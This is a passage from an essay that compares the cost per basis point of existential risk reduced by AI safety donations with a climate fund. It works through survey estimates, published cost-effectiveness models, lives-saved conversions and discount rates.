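
In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The organisers of that event, held at Harvard, asked their audience a similar question beforehand, and the median answer was about 50%. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk, or to work on the subject, are likely to be worried about it already.

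The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly, so that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the rapid scenario, the experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. These forecasts are only a rough guide to existential risk, because civilisation could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and could permanently lose control to AI without mass deaths.

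Even people with similar expertise disagree widely about the size of the risk. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as under 0.01% and Bengio's as 20%, at least 2,000 times higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project with 22 people from opposite sides of the debate. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%.

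AI models' answers vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. These answers are weak evidence that the risk is 10%, because the models have probably learned from much of the same writing, including Ord's.

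### Why a large risk can still be expensive to reduce

The number of basis points a donation removes depends on two things:

basis points per dollar = total risk in basis points × share of the risk removed per dollar

If the risk from AI is 1,000 basis points and a billion dollars removes 1% of it, removing one basis point costs $100 million. The cost rises to $10 billion if a billion dollars removes only 0.01% of the risk.

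A tiny risk can cost just as little to reduce per basis point. Linch Zhang, who has written about funding bars for existential risk, gives the example of asteroids. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at 1 in a million, or 0.01 basis points. If $100,000 could remove a tenth of that risk, it would cost $100 million per basis point, the same as in the first AI example, even though the total risk from asteroids is 100,000 times smaller than the AI risk.

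The size of the risk may also affect the share of it that a dollar removes. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 99% probably thinks the technical problem is extremely hard, or that nobody can slow down the companies involved, and in either case a grant is unlikely to change the outcome. Someone who puts it at 0.1% may think that ordinary engineering will solve the problem without donations. Money probably does the most good when the outcome could easily go either way.

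Estimates of how much society should spend don't show how much risk a donated dollar removes. Jones finds that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades, but only if the spending is effective enough, and our donor still doesn't know how effective it is.

### Asking people what they would pay

In November 2021 Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point. He answered that it should fund projects that reliably cost about $100 million per basis point. At $300 million he leaned towards funding urgent projects, at $1 billion he leaned against funding, and well above $10 billion he would refuse.

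Zhang started from a project that funders had once thought not worth funding but had since come to support. He then adjusted for his optimism and for the money he expected the movement to raise. Another respondent imagined the movement losing $2 billion of the $50 billion it was then thought to have, and guessed that existential risk would rise from 10% to 10.13%, which works out to $154 million per basis point. A third began with $50 million, asked whether they would accept losing that much AI safety funding in exchange for a one-basis-point reduction in risk, and halved the figure to $25 million. A fourth guessed $1 billion per basis point.

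The answers are fairly close together, but they are mostly funding thresholds and rest on the respondents' intuitions about projects whose effects nobody had measured. Later estimates that repeat them add no new evidence. In 2022 Zhang called his figures off-the-cuff and worried that others would rely on them too heavily. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* mentions an unpublished set of cost-effectiveness estimates that takes its prices from his answer.

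The much higher figure of $20 billion comes from an 80,000 Hours interview with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated that saving the world would cost $200 trillion, and dividing by 10,000 gives the cost of a basis point. The estimate came from a study of research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Cotra described it as a conservative lower bound on what the money could achieve. She thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective, so applying the $20 billion figure to AI safety overstates what she believed it would cost.

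### Working back from an assumed answer

One respondent to Zhang's question began with a judgement by Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd expected donations to the Long-Term Future Fund to be 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as donations to a global health fund. The respondent assumed that the health fund saves a life for $4,250 and that removing a basis point saves 800,000 people in expectation:

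$4,250 × 800,000 ÷ 100 = $34 million per basis point

$4,250 × 800,000 ÷ 10 = $340 million per basis point

This calculation is circular if the donor wants to know whether the Long-Term Future Fund is a good use of money, because Todd's opinion on that question is the main input. If he had said 1,000 times, the price would have fallen to $3.4 million without any new evidence about AI. The respondent knew this and presented it as an example of the wrong method.

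The calculation also counts only people who would die in the catastrophe. If Todd was also counting future generations, a donation would need to remove fewer basis points of risk to explain the advantage he saw, so each basis point would cost more.

### Dividing the field's effect by its cost

Sempere's estimate starts from what the whole field has achieved. He published it in July 2026, but SoGive, a charity evaluator, had commissioned it a few years earlier, and he calls it "very old work". The calculation has this form:

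cost per basis point = people × yearly cost per person × years worked ÷ basis points removed

Sempere assumed that AI safety had employed between 300 and 10,000 people, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, for an average of three to seven years. He assumed that together they had lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2% (1 to 200 basis points). Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about 1,700 people, who would have cost roughly $800 million and removed 14 basis points of risk, or $58 million per basis point. When Sempere simulated the full ranges, he got a median of about $27 million per basis point, with a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

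His mean cost per basis point is far higher, at about $94 billion, but the relevant average for a donor with a fixed sum is 136 basis points per billion dollars, or about $7 million per basis point.

The most important input, how much the field has reduced AI risk, has the least evidence. Sempere thought the effect was "not completely insignificant" but definitely below 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable upper limit. Nobody observed this reduction. SoGive suggested in a note that the field might have removed more risk with fewer people and shorter careers, which would lower the cost of reducing risk, but that each person might have cost more, which would raise it.

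Sempere's method also gives an average, while the donor needs the effect of the next dollar. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* raises this objection to a similar calculation, arguing that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would. Sempere partly answers it by pointing to MATS, a selective programme that trains new safety researchers. If a few exceptional people do most of the useful work, and MATS is good at finding them, an extra dollar for MATS could achieve at least as much as the field's average dollar. Even if that is true of MATS, it may not be true of our donor's fund.

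Sempere decided not to use the Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the fund our donor is considering, as a benchmark. He thought its returns fell fairly steeply as it grew, it spent only about an hour on each grant, and its value might vary a hundredfold from year to year.

More optimistic assumptions give a much lower price. In the marginal version of the microdoom calculation, the next person to join the field averts 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point of existential risk. If that person costs $100,000 a year for five years, removing a basis point of risk costs about $1 million. But this estimate depends on the assumption that a large enough field could cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, ten times the most that Sempere thought the field had achieved.

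One of the low estimates looks like an arithmetic mistake. Sempere says an example from an earlier Rethink Priorities model costs $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but his inputs, a 0.6% reduction for $8 billion to $20 billion, give $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

### A model of the marginal dollar

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, compared preparations for a worldwide loss of electricity with safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as people can. They tried to estimate what an extra dollar for AGI safety would achieve once total spending had reached $3 billion.

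Their answer was that each dollar would preserve between 8 × 10^-15 and 5 × 10^-12 of humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe that destroys all of that potential counts as a loss of 1, so a basis point is worth 10^-4:

10^-4 ÷ (5 × 10^-12) = $20 million per basis point

10^-4 ÷ (8 × 10^-15) = $12.5 billion per basis point

Denkenberger has since put the median cost at $2.5 million per one-in-a-million reduction in risk. That equals $250 million per basis point, or 4 basis points per billion dollars.

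The AGI part of the model adapts earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Denkenberger and his co-authors raised the cost of a researcher, replaced the average effect with a marginal one, and dropped one calculation method. These and other changes roughly doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness and made it much more uncertain. Denkenberger and his co-authors tested which inputs mattered most for the electricity work, but didn't do the same for AGI safety. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* compares emergency food sources with AGI safety using the same AGI model, so it doesn't provide a second estimate.

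The 2021 paper's four authors have all worked on preparing for a loss of industry, and some belong to an organisation that raises money for it. They might therefore be inclined to make AGI safety look expensive, whereas most people who answered Zhang's question wanted AI safety funded. It is mildly reassuring that the two groups' cost estimates overlap.

The result still depends heavily on whose judgement is used. The paper includes two sets of inputs for the electricity work, one based largely on Denkenberger's views and a conference poll, and the other on Sandberg's. With the first set, the last dollar of a roughly $30 million programme does 20 times as much good as a dollar for AGI safety, while with the second, the last dollar of a $50 million programme does a twentieth as much.

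An older estimate has an even wider range. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly puts the annual cost of lowering the risk of human extinction by one basis point at $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion. The estimate covers extinction from any cause.

### What has changed since these estimates

*Introducing Impact List* (2026) presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. For AI safety, the site uses $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, or $120 million per basis point. Its creator relied mostly on language models to produce such figures, and the models drew heavily on existing effective altruism research. The estimate is therefore less current than its date suggests, and its agreement with the older figures is unsurprising. The site also doesn't separate average from marginal effects or allow for donations that replace other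 funding.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* values a year of work by an additional early-career researcher as highly as a few million dollars donated to GiveWell's charities. Its author endorses this result only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies, and recommends that readers enter their own numbers. The result is a value for the researcher's work, so our donor still can't learn from it how much it costs to reduce AI risk by a basis point.

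The AI safety field has grown a lot since the older estimates were made. Sempere cites a 2022 count of 100 to 800 full-time workers and allows for a much larger number. Denkenberger now expects total spending on AI safety to far exceed the $3 billion in his model, especially if the total includes the pay of safety staff at AI companies.

Denkenberger and colleagues assume in their electricity work that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. If the same holds for AI safety, the next dollar would do a tenth as much good at $30 billion of total spending as at $3 billion, and Denkenberger's median would fall from 4 basis points per billion dollars to 0.4.

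Some other changes could make donations more effective. Researchers can now run experiments on AI systems that resemble the ones they worry about, and governments are more willing to listen to these researchers. But if powerful AI is close, there is less time for a new researcher to learn the work or for a new law to take effect. It isn't clear which of these effects is largest, so a tenfold adjustment in either direction seems defensible.

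### When safety work adds to the risk

Most of these prices assume that safety work helps. Sempere points out that it may have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. The rationality community, a movement closely tied to early AI safety work, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies' success attracted competitors. His model counts only the positive effect because he considers technical safety research relatively harmless.

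As with the 45Q tax credit, the price depends on the chance of doing harm. If safety work has a 75% chance of lowering the risk and a 25% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect halves, and Sempere's median rises from $27 million to about $53 million per basis point. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the expected effect falls to a fifth of its original size and the median rises to about $134 million.

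The donor could avoid some of this danger by choosing grants that are unlikely to speed up AI. Sempere suggests interpretability, which is research into how AI systems work internally. He also suggests that the damage from drawing attention to AI may already be done, in which case past harm is a poor guide to the effect of the next grant. This argument is persuasive for publicity, now that governments and investors are interested in AI, but less so for research that makes AI products more reliable, because companies may respond by deploying them faster.

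### AI and climate in the same unit

| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's answer, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 |
| Working back from Todd's judgement | $34 million to $340 million | 3 to 29 |
| Sempere, median | $27 million | 37 |
| Sempere, range | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 0.8 to 560 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, median | $250 million | 4 |
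| Denkenberger and colleagues, range | $20 million to $12.5 billion | 0.08 to 50 |
| *Introducing Impact List* | $120 million | 8 |
| Climate at $2 per tonne, total risk of 1 basis point | $7.5 trillion | 0.00013 |
| Climate at $2 per tonne, Halstead's risk to Ord's | $75 trillion to $0.75 trillion | 0.000013 to 0.0013 |

Denkenberger's and Sempere's median estimates for AI safety are 4 and 37 basis points of existential risk removed per billion dollars, about 30,000 and 280,000 times the central climate figure. At these rates, our donor's $100,000 lowers existential risk by between 1 in 25 million and 1 in 2.7 million through AI safety, compared with 1 in 750 billion through the climate fund. Using means instead of medians for AI safety would widen the gap.

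This gap is very uncertain. The ratio is about 60 using the low end of Denkenberger's range and Ord's climate risk, and about 40 million using the high end of Sempere's range and Halstead's climate risk. At the expensive end of the AI Impacts range, removing a basis point of risk costs more than it does through the climate fund with Ord's risk, though the AI Impacts range is not specific to AI.

A higher estimate of climate risk can't close the central gap by itself. Even if climate change were certain to end civilisation, and that risk were spread evenly over this century's emissions, cutting emissions at $2 per tonne would remove only about 1.3 basis points of risk per billion dollars, which is still below Denkenberger's median.

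A lower cost per tonne could close the gap, but it would have to be about $0.00007 or less, which is below the bottom of the interval Ackva gave Grilo in 2022. Grilo drew a mean of 2,340 tonnes per dollar from that interval. At that rate, the climate fund removes about 0.6 basis points of risk per billion dollars, roughly a sixth of Denkenberger's median.

Doubts about the size of AI risk narrow the gap more, especially in combination with other changes. If the AI estimates assume a total risk of about 10%, and a dollar removes a fixed share of it, then accepting LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% cuts Denkenberger's median from 4 to 0.004 basis points per billion dollars. That is still 30 times the central climate figure, but only three times the figure with Ord's climate risk. Also using Grilo's 2024 estimate of 3.41 tonnes per dollar raises the climate fund's figure to about 0.009, above the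 reduced AI figure.

The donor might instead accept that the risk from AI is large but doubt that money can reduce it. At the central climate figure, the two funds would be equally cost-effective if a billion dollars spent on AI safety lowered existential risk by only about 1 in 75 million. The smallest effect in Sempere's range for the whole field is 1 in 10,000, which is 7,500 times larger. No evidence rules out an effect as small as 1 in 75 million, but it would mean that the field's research and policy work had achieved almost nothing.

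The most plausible way for the climate fund to come out ahead is for AI safety grants to do more harm than good. The climate fund would then win on this measure however little risk it removes, provided its own expected effect is positive.

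## Comparing the two for people alive today

AI safety looks tens of thousands of times more cost-effective than the climate fund when the two are compared only on existential risk. That measure excludes deaths from heat and air pollution, which make up most of the harm a climate grant prevents. A donor who cares about people alive today can count those deaths by comparing both causes in lives saved.

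With eight billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk is worth 800,000 lives, so:

cost per life = cost per basis point ÷ 800,000

| Cost per basis point | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| $27 million (Sempere's median) | $34 |
| $100 million | $125 |
| $250 million (Denkenberger's median) | $313 |
| $1 billion | $1,250 |
| $8 billion | $10,000 |
| $20 billion | $25,000 |

Rethink Priorities estimated that climate funds save a life for about $10,000, so AI safety saves lives more cheaply if a basis point costs less than $8 billion. At Denkenberger's median, our donor's $100,000 saves about 320 lives in expectation through AI safety, compared with ten through the climate fund. At Sempere's median, the same donation saves about 3,000 lives in expectation through AI safety.

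For people alive today, AI safety's lead is a factor of about 30 to 300, down from 30,000 to 280,000. Almost all of the climate fund's value to them comes from preventing ordinary deaths. If the fund only reduced extinction risk, at $7.5 trillion per basis point, saving a life would cost about $9.4 million.

Doubts about AI safety matter more when its lead over climate is smaller. To match the climate fund, a billion dollars of safety work now has to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 80,000, up from 1 in 75 million before. The smallest effect Sempere allowed for the whole field, 1 in 10,000, is only eight times the required reduction. At the expensive end of Denkenberger's range, AI safety costs about $15,600 per life and is less cost-effective than climate work.

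Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, made a similar conversion. He used an old 80,000 Hours guess that an extra $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk from AI. Assuming 30 years of spending and Ord's 10% risk, $3 billion would remove ten basis points of risk, which works out to $375 per life. He also got $125 to $1,250 per life from Zhang's figures, although those figures are a proposed funding bar, not a price. He compared both results with $4,500 per life saved by charities such as those that distribute bed nets.

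In the comments, Benjamin Todd guessed that after tens or hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, another donation would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion did. Sempere's median is an average over roughly the first billion, so applying Todd's guess to it gives $340 to $3,400 per life. That is still cheaper than the climate fund, but the top of the range is worse than the best health programmes.

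### What a count of lives leaves out

The conversion counts every existential catastrophe as an extinction, but AI could take permanent control without killing everyone. If one existential catastrophe in ten were an extinction and the rest killed nobody, reducing existential risk by one basis point would save 80,000 lives, and the break-even would fall to $800 million. Denkenberger's median would still be below the break-even, at about $3,100 per life.

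Some projects lower existential risk without protecting many people alive now, such as a refuge that can help survivors rebuild civilisation after nearly everyone else has died. Zhang said some of the projects he found most promising were of this kind, so his figures need a moderate reduction if we count only people alive today. Other projects also prevent disasters that kill millions but fall short of extinction, and the figure of 800,000 doesn't include that benefit.

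The comparison also depends on the ages of the people saved. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* puts the average age of people alive at 38 and their average remaining life at 32.5 years. With eight billion people, reducing existential risk by one basis point therefore saves an expected 26 million years of life. If someone who dies from heat or air pollution loses ten years, the climate fund pays $1,000 per year of life saved, and the break-even rises from $8 billion to $26 billion per basis point. But saving a child under five for $2,550 might add 60 years of life, at about $43 per year. Counting years therefore lowers the break-even against child health programmes from about $2 billion to $1.1 billion.

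In the same analysis, reducing extinction risk costs much more, with a mean of $9,200 per year of life. The analysis assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, and that spending $1 billion a year removes a hundredth of that risk. Those inputs imply roughly $80 billion per basis point, about 300 times Denkenberger's median. The author considered these inputs conservative by the standards of people who work on existential risk.

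If only people alive now count, the timing of deaths also matters. A catastrophe 40 years from now would kill fewer of today's people, and those still alive by then would have fewer years left to lose. This hardly affects the AI estimate if the danger comes within a few years, but it could change the climate estimate a lot. Some late-century victims are already alive, such as a person born in 2023 who dies at 75 in 2098, but younger victims have not been born yet. Rethink Priorities counted future deaths in full. If half of those deaths fall on people not yet born, the climate fund's cost per present life doubles to $20,000 and the break-even rises to $16 billion.

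### Counting the next few generations

In 2023, Rethink Priorities used a wider count that included everyone living over the next 120 to 180 years. It assumed that population and quality of life would stay near today's levels or rise slightly. It compared hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets.

The expected effect of each project has this form:

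expected reduction = chance of any effect × (chance it helps × benefit − chance it harms × harm)

Rethink Priorities varied these inputs across twelve scenarios. The chance that a project has no effect is either 10% or 80%. If it has an effect, the chance that it raises the risk is either 10% or 45%. The harm ranges from 10% to 100% of the benefit of success.

| Scenario | Chance of no effect | Chance of harm if there is an effect | Basis points per billion dollars if it helps | Expected basis points per billion dollars | Value relative to bed nets |
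|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 times |
| 3 | 10% | 45% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 5 | 10% | 45% | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 10 times |
| 7 | 10% | 10% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 44 times |
| 9 | 80% | 45% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 42 times |
| 11 | 10% | 10% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 3,500 times |

A project that removes about 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars is therefore about ten times as good as bed nets. It would also be much better than the climate fund, since saving a life with nets costs about half as much as saving one through the fund. Scenario 9 exceeds 1.5 basis points per billion dollars even though it has an 80% chance of achieving nothing and a 9% chance of making things worse.

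Denkenberger's median of 4 basis points per billion dollars passes this test. Sempere's median of 37 passes easily, but it is about five times the highest expected effect that Rethink Priorities considered possible. The organization called the three scenarios with larger effects implausible.

These results depend on assumed levels of effectiveness and don't estimate how effective any real project is. Rethink Priorities chose the inputs, and every scenario has a positive expected effect. The longer period also favors reducing existential risk. Eight billion people living through 150 years have 1.2 trillion years of life between them, nearly five times what people alive today have left. If a donor counts only people alive today, a project would need to reduce existential risk by very roughly seven basis points per billion dollars, rather than 1.5, to be ten times as good as nets.

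### Putting a price on the lives

Governments often compare life-saving policies in monetary terms, using the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by observing what they pay for bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The EPA, by contrast, has stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

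If the donor assigns the same dollar value to every life, that value doesn't affect the ratio between the two options. At $10 million per life, a dollar to the climate fund saves lives worth $1,000 and a dollar to AI safety, at Denkenberger's median, saves lives worth $32,000, so AI safety is still ahead by a factor of 32.

The comparison is misleading if the two sides value lives differently. At a social cost of carbon of $185 and a cost of $2 per tonne averted, a dollar spent on climate prevents about $93 of damage, which makes AI safety look nearly 350 times better. But the $185 figure discounts later deaths and doesn't value all lives equally, while the AI safety figure values every life at the full $10 million. A donor can avoid this problem by valuing lives the same way on both sides. The climate estimate also needs to include lost income and other damage.

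### Two arguments for public spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on catastrophic risks even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. The average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

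Shulman and Thornley propose a set of policies that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes like this:

0.055% lower risk of death × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion

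About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even without counting anyone born later. These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. Also using $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate raises the ratio to over 20.

The size of the cut in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and suggest that the policies would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is plausible for a package this large, but they don't divide the effect between causes. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the result doesn't show what it costs to reduce AI risk by one basis point.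 The pandemic policies have firmer support because pandemics, unlike AI risk, have a historical record. Outbreaks about as damaging as COVID-19 have happened roughly once a century, and preventing those alone could justify the spending.

The $100,000 per person that Jones would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death comes to $5,000 a year over 20 years, close to his figure of 5% of GDP. This simple version assumes that the money removes the whole risk. He also gives a more cautious estimate that allows for spending to be much less effective:

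0.01 × 1% risk × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

Here 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size, and 180 is the value of a life divided by annual consumption per person.

In his full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years. When Jones varied the inputs in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them. In the baseline case, the best amount also falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective as he assumes.

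The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with a life worth $10 million. Under Jones's assumptions, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000. The first dollars achieve the most, but they return about 40 cents each. The March 2025 draft appears to mix units by measuring spending as a share of ten years' income and the value of a life in years of consumption. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and the cautious estimate falls from 1.8% to about 0.2% a year over a decade.

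Public spending could still be justified, because the result depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is Ord's 10%, the same year's GDP buys a reduction worth $250,000 per person, about three times its cost. Even with a 1% risk, spending could be worth its cost if it is much more effective than Jones assumes.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether governments would pay $10 million per life to prevent an extinction, using asteroid defence as a test case. She estimates that the United States has spent at most about $3 billion on it and lowered the risk to its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This is about $750,000 per American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Spending may be this low partly because a country that deflects an asteroid pays the whole cost while the rest of the world shares the benefit, which is also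 true of much AI safety research. Her estimate reflects what governments have been willing to pay, which may have been too little.

### Why a donor needs a different test

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's paper to argue that AI safety spending is too low by more than three orders of magnitude. A commenter objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's paper. The same money spent on global health would save far more lives, and with much more certainty.

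Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use such values to judge spending on their own citizens. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* makes the same distinction and says that the two numbers "are not in the same units". Strictly, both are dollars per life, but the $10 million is the most that people would pay for their own safety, while the $5,000 is what it costs to save someone else. A government deciding whether to give up some of its citizens' consumption needs the $10 million figure, but a donor who has already decided to give the money away needs the $5,000 figure and should choose whichever charity saves lives at the lowest cost.

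If Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves at least five million lives worldwide, for up to $80,000 each. It passes the government's test, but $80,000 is eight times the climate fund's cost per life. Even with their preferred cut of 0.5 points, the package costs up to $16,000 per life. Our donor would do better to give to the climate fund than to pay for an average share of the package, although the package's best parts may cost much less per life.

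The objection also applies to governments once they care about people abroad. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* uses foreign aid budgets to estimate how much countries value foreign lives, and finds that including this value raises Jones's cautious estimate from 1.8% to 4% of GDP. But a government that wants to save foreign lives can also buy bed nets. For that purpose, AI safety is the better use of money only if it saves a life for less than about $5,000, or $4 billion per basis point reduction in extinction risk.

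## How the value placed on the future sets the exchange rate

The $4 billion limit on what a basis point is worth counts only people alive today. Including later generations raises it, and the size of the increase depends mainly on how heavily the donor discounts the future. If the population stays the same size, the formula is:

value of a basis point = 0.0001 × population × value of a year of life ÷ yearly discount rate

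If there are 10 billion people and a year of life is worth $10,000, a basis point is worth $333 billion at a 3% discount rate and $100 trillion, or 300 times as much, at 0.01%. Dividing by the rate adds up the value of all future years, so a benefit of $1 a year forever is worth $33 today at 3% and $10,000 at 0.01%.

People may use a discount rate because they care less about benefits that come later, or because they care equally about everyone but allow for the chance that humanity will have died out by then.

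### Why the far future swamps ordinary climate harm

*Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund* applies no discount at all. Grilo's ten-billion-year future contains 10^18 lives of 100 years each. A tonne adds only about 1 in 36 quadrillion to the chance of losing that future, but the expected loss is still large:

0.275 basis points per trillion tonnes × 10^18 lives = 27.5 lives per tonne

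Bressler's estimate of deaths from heat is 0.000226 per tonne, about 120,000 times smaller. At $2 per tonne, our donor's $100,000 prevents about eleven heat deaths and, on Grilo's assumptions, saves 1.4 million lives in expectation by lowering existential risk. The donor's view of heat deaths then makes no practical difference to the result.

The same assumptions make the AI safety fund look better too. At Denkenberger's median of 4 basis points per billion dollars, $100,000 saves 40 billion lives in expectation. Treating every existential catastrophe as an extinction, the two sides of the comparison are:

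lives per climate dollar = ordinary deaths averted + (cut in risk × lives at stake)

lives per AI dollar = cut in risk × lives at stake

A comparison in basis points counts only cuts in risk, so AI safety leads by a factor of about 30,000 however many lives are at stake. A comparison in total good also counts the ordinary deaths the climate fund prevents, and that number stays the same however long a future the donor considers. With eight billion lives at stake, preventing ordinary deaths makes up nearly all of the climate fund's value, and AI safety leads by a factor of only about 32. At about 7.5 trillion lives, preventing ordinary deaths and cutting risk contribute equally to the fund's value. Far beyond that, preventing ordinary deaths adds little to the fund's value, and AI safety's lead approaches a factor of 30,000.

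### Discounting one side and not the other

Many comparisons take the climate figure from economics and the AI figure from philosophy. Models of the social cost of carbon discount the future, while arguments about existential risk often don't.

The 2023 version of DICE, described in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, uses a discount rate that averages 3.9% a year between 2020 and 2100. Economists usually build such rates from this formula:

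discount rate = ρ + η × growth in consumption

Here ρ (rho) is pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit counts for less simply because it comes later. DICE sets it at 1% a year. The rest of the discount rate accounts for later generations being richer. It depends on η, the number also used in equity weighting, which DICE sets at 1.5. Barrage and Nordhaus, who built this version of DICE, chose both numbers to match market interest rates.

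Rising incomes are a good reason to discount a dollar lost in 2100, but not a death in 2100. A donor who accepts DICE's rate of pure time preference should therefore discount lives at 1% a year, not 3.9%. Even a 1% rate reduces Grilo's estimate of 10^20 future years of life to the equivalent of 10^12, which is about four times what people alive today have left.

Using GIVE's social cost of carbon, which assumes a discount rate of about 2%, each dollar spent on climate prevents about $93 of damage. At the same 2%, a basis point is worth $500 billion by the formula above, so a dollar spent on AI safety is worth $2,000 at Denkenberger's median, about 22 times as much as a dollar spent on climate. If the donor instead uses a rate of 0.01% for AI safety and keeps 2% for climate, a dollar spent on AI safety is worth $400,000, about 4,300 times as much.

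Most of that jump comes from the mismatch. A 0.01% rate would also raise the social cost of carbon, because much of the damage comes late. If ordinary damage rose tenfold, for example, a dollar spent on climate would prevent about $925 of ordinary damage and $13 of existential risk. AI safety would then be about 430 times as cost-effective as climate spending, so the mixed comparison would have overstated its advantage tenfold.

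However, using the same discount rate for both causes doesn't always help climate. Suppose that only people alive today count on the AI side, that an AI catastrophe would come in 10 years, and that the climate deaths would come in 70. A 1% annual discount rate cuts the weight of the AI deaths by about a tenth and the weight of the climate deaths by about half, so AI safety's cost-effectiveness rises from 32 times that of climate to about 58 times.

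A donor who is unsure of the rate should average the values that the candidate rates imply, not the rates themselves. If 3% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the average value of a basis point is about $50 trillion. At the average rate of 1.5%, it would be only $660 billion. The low rate dominates because it can make the value of the future almost unlimited, while a high rate can't push that value below zero.

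The same thing happens with the social cost of carbon. In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) used survey data on 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate how each person weighs the future. They then calculated a social cost of carbon for each respondent, which averaged $30.50 per tonne of carbon, or about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A single calculation using the respondents' average preferences gave less than a fifth of that. A patient minority pulled the average up, so it exceeded the individual figure for about 77% of respondents. In other versions of the model, averaging people's results instead of their preferences multiplied the figure by between 2.7 and 195.

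Averaging makes sense if the donor is unsure about a fact, such as the yearly chance of extinction. It is more controversial when people disagree about what matters, because it gives the most patient people most of the influence.

### Thorstad's case for a smaller future

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a basis point is worth far less than these undiscounted figures suggest, even if everyone counts equally no matter when they live. He objects to how other researchers handle cumulative risk, background risk and population.

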